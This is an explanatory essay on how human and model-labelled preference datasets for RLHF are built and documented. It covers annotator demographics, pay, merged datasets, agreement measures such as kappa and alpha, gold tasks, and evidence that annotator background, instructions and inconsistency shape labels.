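GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback, so most of the usual questions about annotators, such as their nationality and hourly wage, don't apply. Lambert explains that developers build preference pairs from these scores by matching the highest-scoring answer with a randomly chosen answer that scored lower. The preferred answer in a pair may therefore have scored much higher than the other or only slightly higher.

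Wang and colleagues point out in the HelpSteer3 paper that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. GPT-4 also picked the right answer only 86% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. (They were promoting a rival dataset with human labels, and GPT-4 is now a very old model.) GPT-4's preferences affect every label in UltraFeedback, whereas one person's odd preferences partly cancel out in a dataset with a thousand annotators.

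For a dataset labelled by models, the equivalent of a demographic table would give the exact model version and its instructions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) comes close. Its makers gave the labelling models the same guidelines as their human annotators, leaving out the sentences about using language models and, for models that couldn't browse, those about searching the web. Each model also saw up to eight labelled examples. The paper names the models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several open ones, and its makers supply the full prompts separately. They also replaced weaker models with newer ones during the project, so a reader who wanted a full account of a particular pair would need to know which model labelled it, just as a buyer of human data needs to know which version of the guidelines applied.

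### The datasets side by side

In the table below, "not stated" means the developer's paper doesn't give the information, and "not done" means the developer reports skipping the step. The table omits PRISM because its makers designed it as a study of people.

| | InstructGPT | HH-RLHF | Llama 2 | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Upwork and Scale AI | Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork | Vendor not stated | Scale AI | Scale AI and Translated | GPT-4 |
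| Number of annotators | About 40 | About 30 regulars and a larger occasional group | Not stated | About 1,000 | Over 6,400 | One model |
| Location and demographics | Survey of 19 people | Survey of 143 people | Not stated | All in the United States, other details not stated | Countries for each part, other details not stated | Not applicable |
| Pay | Not stated | Aimed well above California's minimum wage | Not stated | Policy but no amounts | Policies but no amounts | Not applicable |
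| Screening | Test of agreement with researchers | Check of writing quality, with agreement filter not done | Described | Largely as for the first HelpSteer | Degree, work experience or fluency for specialist parts | Not applicable |
| Guidelines published | In full for the final evaluation | Excerpts | In part | Yes | Yes | Yes, as prompts |
| Agreement reported | 73% between annotators | 63% with researchers | Not stated for the comparisons | Kappa of 0.79 for helpfulness, after filtering | Kappa of 0.89, after filtering | Not applicable |
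| Labels per item | Mostly one | One | Not stated | Closest three kept | Closest three kept | One model's scores |

Pay is documented in the least detail. Anthropic aimed to pay "significantly above the minimum wage in California" and raised its rates when slow models made tasks take longer. Nvidia describes Scale's policy in terms of skills, local living costs and various fair-pay standards, and says that Translated's active workers earn at least their local minimum wage. Readers can't work out an annotator's hourly pay from any of this. OpenAI asked its labelers whether the pay was fair, and 17 of the 19 who replied agreed that it was. The survey was anonymous, which makes this more believable, but the least satisfied labelers may not have answered or may already have left.

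Missing information is also hard to interpret. Meta may have measured agreement on every batch of Llama 2 comparisons and left the figures out of the paper. Anthropic's "not done" is more informative because it comes with reasons. Its researchers tried having workers review one another's conversations, and found that people who discussed harder subjects got lower agreement scores. Filtering by those scores would have removed some of the most interesting conversations.

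### What disappears when datasets are merged

Many developers combine several of these datasets for training. RLHFlow, an open-source research project, did this in 2024 to train a reward model. Its mixture includes HH-RLHF, the first HelpSteer, UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels, and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which compares pairs of Reddit comments and treats the one with the higher vote score as better.

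RLHFlow combined the sources by converting them to one format, in which each record holds a chosen conversation and a rejected one. Suppose the question about the neighbour had appeared in all four sources, and answer A had won each time. In HH-RLHF, that would mean one American worker liked A better. In the Reddit data, A would have received more votes from whoever was reading that day. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 would have given A a higher score, and in HelpSteer, a trained annotator would have done so. The merged file would contain four records that look the same, and training the reward model on them would give each one equal weight.

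Whoever merges the datasets also has to decide how to convert scores to wins. If an annotator gives A 3 for helpfulness and 4 for correctness, and gives B 4 for helpfulness and 3 for correctness, the winner depends on which score counts. That decision becomes part of the new dataset's rules, and readers can't learn about it from the original guidelines.

HH-RLHF shows how much such details can matter, because it combines two datasets. In one, workers asked for help and picked the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful answer, so their choices have to be reversed before a model can learn harmlessness from them. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one dataset did much worse than chance on the other. A model trained on both learned to handle both, so mixing them isn't harmful in itself. Anthropic could find the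 conflict because it knew which task each comparison came from and could test the model on each task separately. Someone with only the merged file would see an average score and might never notice the conflict.

Even careful readers can lose track of the sources in a mixed dataset. In the HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues sort reward models by their training data and put RLHFlow's under "Trained with GPT-4 Generated Data". This label makes sense for a company worried about OpenAI's terms of use, since a single GPT-4 source is enough to restrict what the company may do with the model. But it omits the other people whose preferences the model learned, including Anthropic's workers, Scale's annotators and many Reddit users.

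Developers also merge existing mixtures into new ones. According to the HelpSteer3 paper, the Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference datasets both combine selected data from earlier collections, some labeled by humans and some by models. HelpSteer2 is among these sources. Its guidelines, its vendor's name and its estimate of how much work Nvidia discarded are still available, but a developer that downloads a later mixture has to trace each record to its origin before it can use them. A column naming the source of each record would prevent much of this loss of information and take almost no work to add.

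### Is any model's preference data fully open?

Lambert states that, as of 2026, no open model comes with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. HH-RLHF is consistent with this, because Anthropic released the comparisons and described the process in detail but has never released the models.

Open Assistant, a volunteer project from 2023, conflicts with a literal reading of Lambert's statement. Volunteers wrote and ranked conversations in 35 languages, and the project published the data, its instructions to contributors and models trained on the data. Lambert may have meant only current models, or only data from paid annotators. Either limit would exclude Open Assistant, since its models are long out of date and its contributors were unpaid.

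Nvidia is the strongest candidate among buyers of vendor data, and Lambert names its HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preferences. Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer3 to train reward models, which they then used to improve a chat model. Anyone can download the comparisons and read the guidelines. But they built their best reward models on an instruction-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.3. Meta trained the earlier Llama 3 models on private human comparisons and very probably did the same for this one, so some of the preferences that shaped the reward models are still secret.

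One of the HelpSteer2 reward models avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues started with the base version of Llama 3, which Meta had not yet trained on preferences, and trained it only on HelpSteer2. All the human ratings that shaped its scores are therefore in a public dataset. But a reward model only scores answers and can't hold a conversation, so it probably isn't what Lambert means by an open model.

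Neither account of the methods is complete. Nvidia's papers don't reproduce the vendors' training courses, the clarifications annotators received during the work, or individual annotators' entry test results. Nvidia may not have all of this material, and some of it may belong to Scale AI and Translated.

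## How much does it matter who the annotators are and what they were told?

Suppose a developer wants to teach its model how long an answer should be, and its vendor uses two groups of annotators. Group A prefers the shorter of two answers 80% of the time, and group B prefers it 30% of the time. If A makes 70% of the comparisons and B makes 30%, annotators prefer the shorter answer in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65% of them. The best-fitting reward gap is then ln(0.65/0.35), or +0.62 in favour of the shorter answer. If the vendor swaps the shares, annotators prefer the shorter answer in only 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 45% of comparisons, and the gap becomes −0.20, so the data trains the model to write longer answers instead of shorter ones.

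The two files have the same prompts, answers and columns, and each side wins many comparisons in both. The learned preference reverses when A's share falls below 40%, but the files don't record that share.

New instructions can have the same effect. Suppose the vendor keeps the 70/30 mix, but the developer adds a guideline about completeness that makes both groups 20 percentage points less likely to pick the shorter answer. Group A now picks it 60% of the time and group B 10%, so the shorter answer wins 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 45% of the time. A developer that merges the batches and later finds a drop from 65% to 45% can't tell from the labels whether the people changed or the instructions did.

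The reversal happens only if the groups are on opposite sides of 50%. If A preferred the shorter answer 60% of the time and B 52%, every mix of the two groups would favour the shorter answer, and the gap would only vary between 0.08 and 0.41. So the practical questions are how much real groups differ and how much of that difference remains after training.

### Do groups of annotators give different labels?

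The cleanest way to compare annotators is to have them all judge the same items. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 Americans of varied ages and ethnic backgrounds each judged 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The researchers dropped 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 judgments per conversation. A conversation counted as unsafe for a rater if that rater saw a problem under any of 16 safety questions.

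*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) includes an exchange in which the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters, so the majority label would depend on who was on the panel.

They picked that exchange as an illustration, though, and it isn't typical. When they analysed it together with a second DICES collection, for a total of 252 raters and 1,340 conversations, neither race nor gender had a clear effect on its own. Combinations of the two did. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either gender to see a problem. A demographic table that lists gender and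 ethnicity separately would hide this. (The paper also reports a strong effect of age, but its text and a figure caption give opposite directions.)

A statistical model with one term for each rater and one for each conversation accounted for 58.8% of the variation in ratings. Adding demographics and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. Each rater's term already includes any effect of their background, so the small increase doesn't show that background hardly matters. It does suggest that a developer with an ID number for each annotator, and enough ratings from each, would learn little more about those same people from their demographics.

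Studies of offensive language give similarly mixed results. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) reports that Black annotators rated the same online comments about 0.29 points more offensive on a five-point scale than White annotators did, and that Hispanic annotators rated them about 0.30 points less offensive. Women's and men's ratings didn't differ significantly. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed those ratings with an added term for each annotator and found that no demographic trait had a clear effect on its own. It found the same in a hate-speech dataset with 1,385 annotators.

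The extra term matters because each of the 262 annotators in the original study rated about 50 comments. Suppose three of a group's ten members are lenient. An analysis that ignores individuals treats their 150 ratings as 150 separate pieces of evidence about the group, when they reflect the habits of three people. But the method Maurer and colleagues use pushes weak effects towards zero, so it could have hidden small but real differences. Some combinations still had an effect under this method. For example, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'.

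Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tried to predict how individual annotators would label toxic comments in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. Adding the annotators' demographics did not significantly improve the predictions. The fallacy in the title is assuming that a particular woman will judge as the average woman does.

A group difference that explains little of the overall variation can still be large for certain items. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributed 92% of the variation in sexism labels to differences between the tweets, leaving 8% for demographics and unexplained error together. Gender and age had no significant effect, but the odds that a Black annotator would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White annotator. At that ratio, about 5% of Black annotators would call a tweet sexist if 1% of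 White annotators did, and about 85% would if White annotators were evenly split. Preference datasets may contain a larger share of such borderline cases, since both answers often come from the same model.

All these studies use offensive or provocative text, and annotators' backgrounds probably matter less when they compare two pieces of code.

### Who should pick the model?

PRISM, which links people's ratings to their survey answers, covers a wider range of conversations. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used it to rank 21 models and checked how the ranking changed depending on whose ratings they included. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Participants chose their own topics, so some of these shifts may reflect what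 people asked about rather than what they liked. The researchers reduced this problem by using equal numbers of everyday, value-related and controversial conversations per person, but they couldn't remove it.

Chance also affects the results. With random samples of 100 people, the order of the top ten models was close to random. OpenAI and Anthropic got most of their early data from even smaller groups. Each of those annotators made many more judgments than a PRISM participant, but the extra judgments still reflect the tastes of the same few people.

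Kirk and colleagues also simulated panels that each chose one model for everybody. In the American sample, panels of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the whole population less well than those chosen by representative panels. Panels of 100 White people chose models that suited the whole population slightly better than those chosen by representative panels but suited people who weren't White less well, so an average satisfaction score would have made the White panels look like the better choice.

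When people were shown four models together, even the most popular one was their first choice at most 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Even with a perfectly representative panel, most people would still get a model they wouldn't have picked.

### Do the differences reach the trained model?

Developers use preferences to change a model, so having panels choose between finished models is a simplification. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and trained models on different groups' ratings. Each person rated five responses from a shared set of 1,761, all to prompts about gender. The responses came from a model with no safety filtering, so many were unpleasant.

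The groups' ratings differed noticeably. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. (These figures come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they are probably differences in odds and not in points on the scale.)

The researchers then fine-tuned seven open models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Training on women's ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.035 more than training on men's. Training on liberals' ratings raised the emotional awareness score by 0.049 compared with conservatives', and training on White participants' ratings raised it by 0.046 compared with Black participants'. All three differences were small but statistically significant. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity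 by 0.242, about seven times the difference between women's and men's data. Whether the toxicity ratings came from women or men made no significant difference to emotional awareness.

One likely reason for the small effects is that the training method, direct preference optimisation, learns from comparisons. If men rate every response as slightly less toxic than women do, both groups still rank the responses in the same order. People within each group also disagreed a lot, with no group scoring above 0.44 for toxicity on a chance-corrected measure of agreement.

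GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models for emotional awareness, and its standard may be closer to that of White liberals, even though it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The scores therefore don't establish that training on Black participants' ratings makes a model less emotionally aware. A fairer test would also have each group rate the models trained on its own feedback.

How the ratings were handled mattered at least as much as which group they came from. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when every rating was kept, but by 0.158 when only the majority's verdict on each response was used. Keeping every rating also gives the model more training examples, which could explain some of the gap. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because averaging the ratings leaves one label per response, as majority voting does, and reduced toxicity by 0.229. Using only responses on which all raters agreed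 reduced it by just 0.039, but raters disagreed on 85% of the responses, so little data was left. In this experiment, a buyer would have gained more from knowing how the vendor merged the ratings than from knowing the raters' gender.

Annotators' choices can also reveal a disagreement only if the answers they compare differ on it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model only produces secular replies, the two groups' choices will not reveal this disagreement, however carefully the vendor recruits annotators.

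To test the effect on training, Zhang and colleagues replaced the annotators with an AI judge that always picked the answer closer to one set of values, such as traditional or secular ones, as in the extreme case where every annotator wants the same thing. With answers sampled in the usual way, even from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models barely moved towards those values and beat the original model only about as often as chance. When the researchers instead told a single model to write four answers that represent diverse values, the fine-tuned models beat the original about 70–90% of the time. So a buyer who wants to know whose values a dataset contains also needs to know how the developer or vendor produced the answers.

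The same team surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that values varied widely within each one. Nvidia's breakdown of the HelpSteer3 annotators by country is therefore probably a weak guide to what those annotators value.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compares reward models' scores with the survey opinions of demographic groups. How well a reward model matched people's opinions depended more on the model than on the group. But different models tended to match the same groups best, with a correlation of 0.67 between their rankings. This doesn't show that annotators caused the pattern, because reward models also reflect opinions in the text used to train them before preference training, and many are trained on the same public datasets.

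### What happens when the instructions change?

Experiments on instructions have to separate what people want from how they answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* with a simple driving game, in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Participants compared two short clips of driving. One clip might collect more points, while the other made better moves towards the goal. Either is a reasonable basis for a preference, but a learning algorithm has to assume that people use one or the other.

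The researchers tried to steer people towards a particular criterion. Showing them the relevant calculations worked well, as did training them. Changing only the question also shifted their choices, but the effect was significant only for some criteria and settings. In a follow-up where people had to apply their training to a new task, the training had no effect for one criterion, possibly because the exercise was too tiring. The points in the game stayed the same throughout, so the shifts came from the instructions rather than from a change in what counted as good driving.

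Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that this conflict between judging outcomes and judging decisions mostly disappears when people compare single chatbot answers. It could matter a great deal for agents that work in many steps. Suppose one agent books the boss's trip to Shanghai without checking the calendar and happens to get the dates right, while another checks everything but finds no seats left. An annotator who judges outcomes will prefer the first agent, and one who judges decisions will prefer the second.

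For chatbots, *Skywork-Reward-V2* includes an experiment in which the same annotators labelled three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points. When they also received guidelines and notes on each task, such as how controversial it was and which qualities the answer should have, the improvement was 1.1 points. This 0.7-point difference is only slightly larger than the 0.6-point difference beforehand between reward models trained on the three sets. The annotators also received the guidelines and notes together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the guidelines.

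Neither experiment tested how changing a single rule in a chatbot's guidelines affects the retrained chatbot. It is therefore safer to say that instructions can change labels than to estimate how much a typical revision changes a model.

### What are the annotators there to do?

In DICES, the majority of raters disagreed with an in-house safety expert on 34% of the conversations. In almost all of these, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe. The raters got about a third of the conversations wrong if their job was to apply the company's safety policy, but if it was to show what the public considers unsafe, the expert was a poor guide.

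Coyne argues that developers should decide which of his three roles annotators will play before recruiting anyone, since each role calls for different people, questions and checks. If annotators extend the designers' judgment, a developer should choose people who agree with the designers and ask something like which answer best fits company policy. Disagreements among these annotators are mostly noise. The mix of groups A and B shouldn't matter as long as both follow the rules, so the developer mainly needs to know what the rules were and how the vendor tested people on them.

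Annotators who supply evidence about facts need relevant knowledge. In the case of the neighbour on blood thinners, a developer should want annotators with medical training, and would learn little from knowing their politics. Annotators who supply evidence about a community's views, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive, should represent that community. The developer should also record how they split, not just which answer won, so that a 65% majority can be distinguished from a 95% majority. Coyne advises against using either gold tasks or agreement scores when collecting evidence about a community's views.

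Annotators with authority help make the decision itself, a bit like a small legislature. Coyne thinks this role suits political controversies, such as whether a model should take a side or decline to answer. The annotators would need to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer would have to agree to respect their decisions. Contractors who know the developer only as "the client" are far from meeting these conditions.

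| Role of the annotators | What a buyer most needs to know | What matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | Guidelines and their versions, and results on gold tasks written by the designers | Whether annotators resemble the public |
| Supply evidence about facts | Qualifications, and access to reliable sources | Whether annotators resemble the public, except where experience of a harm helps people to recognise it |
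| Supply evidence about a community's views | Which community they come from, how the vendor selected them, and individual labels | Agreement with the designers or with one another |
| Hold authority | Random or representative selection, and the developer's commitment to follow the result | Expertise, and agreement with the designers |

Coyne recommends separate collections for separate qualities because he doesn't expect one role to suit a whole dataset. Doctors might judge the medical advice, for example, while the tone follows the developer's own rules. He leaves open who should decide how much weight to give a warm tone relative to sound advice.

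The annotators' role also affects how to judge Anthropic's early decision to leave "helpful" and "harmless" mostly undefined. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, object that this avoids deciding what acceptable behaviour is and invites inconsistent labels. Their objection is strong if the annotators were meant to apply a standard, but weaker if Anthropic wanted their independent views. In the second case, though, Coyne points out that Anthropic's guidance on Slack would have made those views less independent.

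A vendor can create this kind of conflict without the developer's knowledge. Suppose a developer orders judgments from a broad sample of the public, and the vendor removes everyone who often fails its usual gold tasks. The recruitment figures would still show a broad sample, but the people left would be those who agreed with whoever wrote the gold answers. If the developer then announced that the public had shaped its model, it would be making what Coyne calls a misattribution, because it would appear to share responsibility for the model's behaviour with people whose dissenting answers never reached the training data.

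## What do agreement scores and quality checks show?

For four of the six datasets compared earlier, the developers published a figure for annotators' agreement with each other or with researchers. Buyers can easily misread these figures because the same labels can produce a high or low score, depending on how and when agreement is calculated.

### Three measures of agreement

If two annotators judge the same 100 pairs of answers and pick the same winner in 80, their raw agreement is 80%. Some of this could be luck, since two people choosing by coin flip would agree on about 50 pairs.

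Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for luck:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement expected if both people labelled at random but picked the first answer as often as they actually did. If each picks it half the time, P_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. If each picks it 70% of the time, P_e rises to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and kappa falls to 0.22/0.42 = 0.52, even though they still agree on 80 pairs.

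Whether the lower kappa is fair depends on why the annotators favoured the first answer. If the software shuffles the answers, a 70% preference for the first one is probably habit. But if the developer always puts its newer model's answer first, the annotators may have chosen it more often because it was better, and their score would then be lower because they judged correctly.

The correction for chance agreement becomes severe when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators check 100 conversations for safety and each flags five, but only two conversations are flagged by both. They agree on 94 conversations, yet kappa is 0.37. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, that is more stable with such lopsided labels. In this example, AC1 is 0.93. A vendor could truthfully report 94%, 0.37 or 0.93. A developer worried about safety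 would learn more from being told that each annotator passed three of the five conversations the other flagged.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, which is useful because annotators on a large project rarely all judge the same items. It can also give larger disagreements more weight. On HelpSteer3's scale from −3 to +3, scores of +2 and +3 are one point apart, while −3 and +3 are six apart. With squared distances, the second disagreement counts 36 times as much as the first.

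For the 100 pairs, alpha is 0.60 when both annotators pick the first answer half the time and 0.53 when both pick it 70% of the time. James writes that alpha equals kappa for two annotators with no missing labels, but the two can differ slightly because kappa uses how often each annotator picks each label, while alpha pools those frequencies. The difference rarely matters in practice. If one annotator picks the first answer 70% of the time and the other 50%, kappa is 0.60 and alpha is 0.59.

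Agreement scores are less precise when the sample is small. With only 100 pairs, a kappa of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.76. One popular scale calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", so the true level of agreement could be either.

Even a precise agreement score doesn't measure whether the labels are right. If every annotator picked the longer answer without reading either, they would agree perfectly. James warns that biased or oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement, as can tight deadlines, because hurried people fall back on shortcuts. Three annotators who know nothing about blood thinners might all prefer the warm answer about the neighbour. If a nurse joined the panel and disagreed with them, the data would improve but the score would fall.

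### How filtering raises the score

Suppose two annotators agree on 70 of 100 pairs. The vendor drops 20 of the 30 disputed pairs and delivers the other 80. Agreement in the delivered set is 70/80, or 87.5%. If both annotators pick each side equally often, kappa rises from 0.40 to 0.75, even though their judgments are no better than before.

A developer may reasonably drop disputed pairs to avoid training on choices that people can't agree about. But the 87.5% figure poorly predicts how these annotators will do on the next 100 pairs. The trained model will also be asked the kinds of questions they disagreed on, after learning from fewer examples of them.

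Nvidia's public HelpSteer2 dataset leaves out samples with high disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, put them back and found a kappa of 0.39, compared with the 0.79 that Nvidia reported after filtering. The two figures aren't fully comparable because Nvidia's is for helpfulness scores, while the lower one is apparently for preferences calculated from the difference between two scores, which adds noise.

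Research on students' reflective writing offers a cleaner comparison. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) describes an earlier project in which pairs of annotators first reached kappas of 0.10 to 0.51. The researchers kept the sentences on which most annotators agreed, had their two most consistent annotators settle the remaining disagreements, and then reported kappas of 0.35 to 0.67.

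A buyer therefore needs several facts beside the score:

| What to report with the score | How it can change the figure |
|---|---|
| Items: how many, and who chose them | Annotators may agree on 100 easy practice pairs and then disagree on the real ones. |
| Raters per item, and whether they worked independently | If each annotator is right 80% of the time, two of them agree on 68% of pairs, but two majority votes of three people agree on 81%. |
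| Stage of measurement | Agreement may rise after training, after reviewers' corrections and again after filtering. |
| Exclusions: pairs, labels and people | Dropping 20 disputed pairs turns 70% into 87.5%. |
| Measure and confidence interval | The same safety labels give 94%, 0.37 or 0.93. |

In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course by survey researchers, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) warn that showing annotators an AI's suggested label can bias them towards accepting it. Two annotators who see the same suggestion may therefore agree because they both accepted it rather than because they independently chose the same label.

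### What do gold tasks and audits catch?

Vendors use gold tasks mainly to catch annotators who aren't paying attention. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, conclude that a good gold task needs a nearly certain answer and must look like ordinary work. For example, a task could ask annotators to choose between a correct sum and a wrong one. The question about the neighbour would be a bad gold task unless the guidelines clearly put medical safety above warmth. In an experiment on Prolific, their gold tasks revealed more about annotators' behaviour than standard survey attention checks, which tell people to pick a particular option.

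Many careless annotators can pass a short test. An annotator who reads half the pairs carefully and flips a coin for the rest will get gold tasks with clear answers right 75% of the time. This annotator has a 53% chance of passing a test of 10 such tasks with a pass mark of 80%. If the test has 100 tasks, the chance falls to about 15%.

How much a company gains from checking more tasks also depends on how it pays annotators for good results. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares payment schemes with an ideal in which the company can see exactly how carefully each person works. When annotators earn a bonus for passing a test, quadrupling the number of checked tasks eventually reduces the shortfall from this ideal by slightly more than half. The same increase reduces the shortfall by three quarters when pay rises in proportion to measured quality.

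A larger limitation is that gold tasks need answers that are certain, so they mostly test easy judgments. An annotator can pass all of them and still misjudge the neighbour's case.

A reviewer's audit can catch harder mistakes, such as a misread guideline or a factual error. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe expert checking as the industry's usual method, but argue that it works poorly for preferences because careful people can disagree. Suppose the public splits 73 to 27 on every pair. A careful annotator and a careful reviewer, both chosen at random from that public, will agree on 61% of pairs, while an annotator who flips a coin will agree with the reviewer on 50%. A company would have to check about 190 pairs to tell the careful annotator from the coin flipper with reasonable confidence.

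One suggested check is to give annotators some of the same pairs twice. A careful person with settled tastes should make the same choice again, whereas someone choosing at random has only a 0.4% chance of matching all of eight earlier choices. But someone who always picks the longer answer would also pass. Developers can't use repeats or gold tasks when ordinary users choose between two answers in a chatbot. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) points out that the company controls neither what users ask nor how often they answer.

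Annotators' written reasons are a weaker safeguard than they seem. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 people on Prolific compared pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and they failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One person had picked a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but then praised the other answer, which confused Lucifer with a planet, for its "specific and accurate information". Explanations written after unnoticed swaps were about as long as the genuine ones and took about as long to write. The experiment shows that people can write a plausible defence of a choice they never made. It doesn't prove that their original choices were arbitrary, because the page didn't show the two answers side by side and participants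 had little reason to suspect a trick.

### When annotators learn to match the reviewer

Eckman and colleagues contrast a common way to train annotators with a better one. In the common approach, annotators get a PDF of instructions, start work at once, and have their labels checked at the end. In the better one, they first pass a set of gold tasks, report unclear rules early, and work while someone monitors agreement. Calibration rounds of this kind can reveal a bad guideline before it affects thousands of labels.

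Quality checks also change how annotators choose. If agreement with the reviewer rises from 70% in the first round to 90% in the third, the annotators may understand the guidelines better, or they may have learned that this reviewer likes bullet points. Annotators who could lose their jobs over mismatches have good reason to pick the answer they expect the reviewer to pick, even if they think another is better.

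One way to find out is to have an expert who took no part in the training judge the same pairs. If the annotators now agree more with the reviewer but no more with this expert, they have probably learned the reviewer's tastes. This is most harmful if the developer hired them to show what the public thinks.

### Do annotators agree with themselves?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels don't record a preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. People also form opinions on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. The team looked for signs of this in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026). For PluriHarms, 100 people recruited through Prolific each rated the same 150 requests to an AI for harmfulness,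 from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues deliberately included many borderline requests.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person gave a model's identical answers to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One participant rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real opinion and that 14 reflected opinions formed on the spot. They examined only inconsistent cases, so these numbers don't show how common the problem is.

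Their wider counts of inconsistency in PRISM are hard to interpret because the main text reports it in 20% of 683 pairs of similar items, while an appendix reports it in 55% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. The larger set probably includes different models' answers to the same prompt, which a person could reasonably score differently.

PluriHarms compared people's ratings of three pairs of requests that it treated as equivalent despite different wording. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person rated one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and the other at 0. But one of these requests mentions ignoring alarms and the other maximising power, so some people may have seen a real difference.

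For their best-known results, they used another measure, the inconsistency ratio. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme by the average variance in random sets of the same person's ratings. If someone's privacy ratings have a variance of 300 and the random sets average 600, the ratio is 0.5. A low ratio means the person rates requests on the same theme similarly, and a ratio near 1 means the theme makes little difference.

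People with ratios below the median rated requests 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than people above it. The abstract presents this gap as the shift in mean ratings from filtering out inconsistent annotators. But if the two halves are equal in size, removing one shifts the overall mean by only half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

The team also simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each request and taking the majority's verdict, with 50 points as the threshold for harm. According to the abstract, filtering flipped the majority label for 18.6% of requests. According to the appendix, 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%) flipped when the team drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 flipped when it drew only from the less consistent half. Together these make 28 labels, or 18.7%, so the abstract's figure apparently adds the two results. A developer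 that kept only the more consistent annotators would see 11.3% of labels flip.

Even this smaller figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how many requests would flip if a random half of the annotators were kept. That would also flip some borderline requests, and PluriHarms has unusually many of them.

The ratio is also a questionable measure of inconsistency, because it compares ratings of different requests. A careful person who rates a mild privacy question at 10 and a serious one at 90 gets a high ratio, while someone who rates every privacy request at 95 gets a low one. This could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. The participants rated requests instead of choosing between answers. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by the ratio would improve a reward model.

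The researchers have stronger evidence that people sometimes contradict themselves on identical items. To check for this cheaply, they recommend that vendors repeat 5–8% of each person's tasks, with at least 20 other tasks in between. In their example, 10,000 labels at 50 cents each cost $5,000, and 500 repeats add $250. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per person enough, but the resulting estimate is rough, since a person who makes the same choice 80% of the time could easily match on 13 to 19 of 20 repeats. They also found that demographics and personality barely predicted who was inconsistent, so a vendor can't avoid the problem by recruiting different kinds of people.

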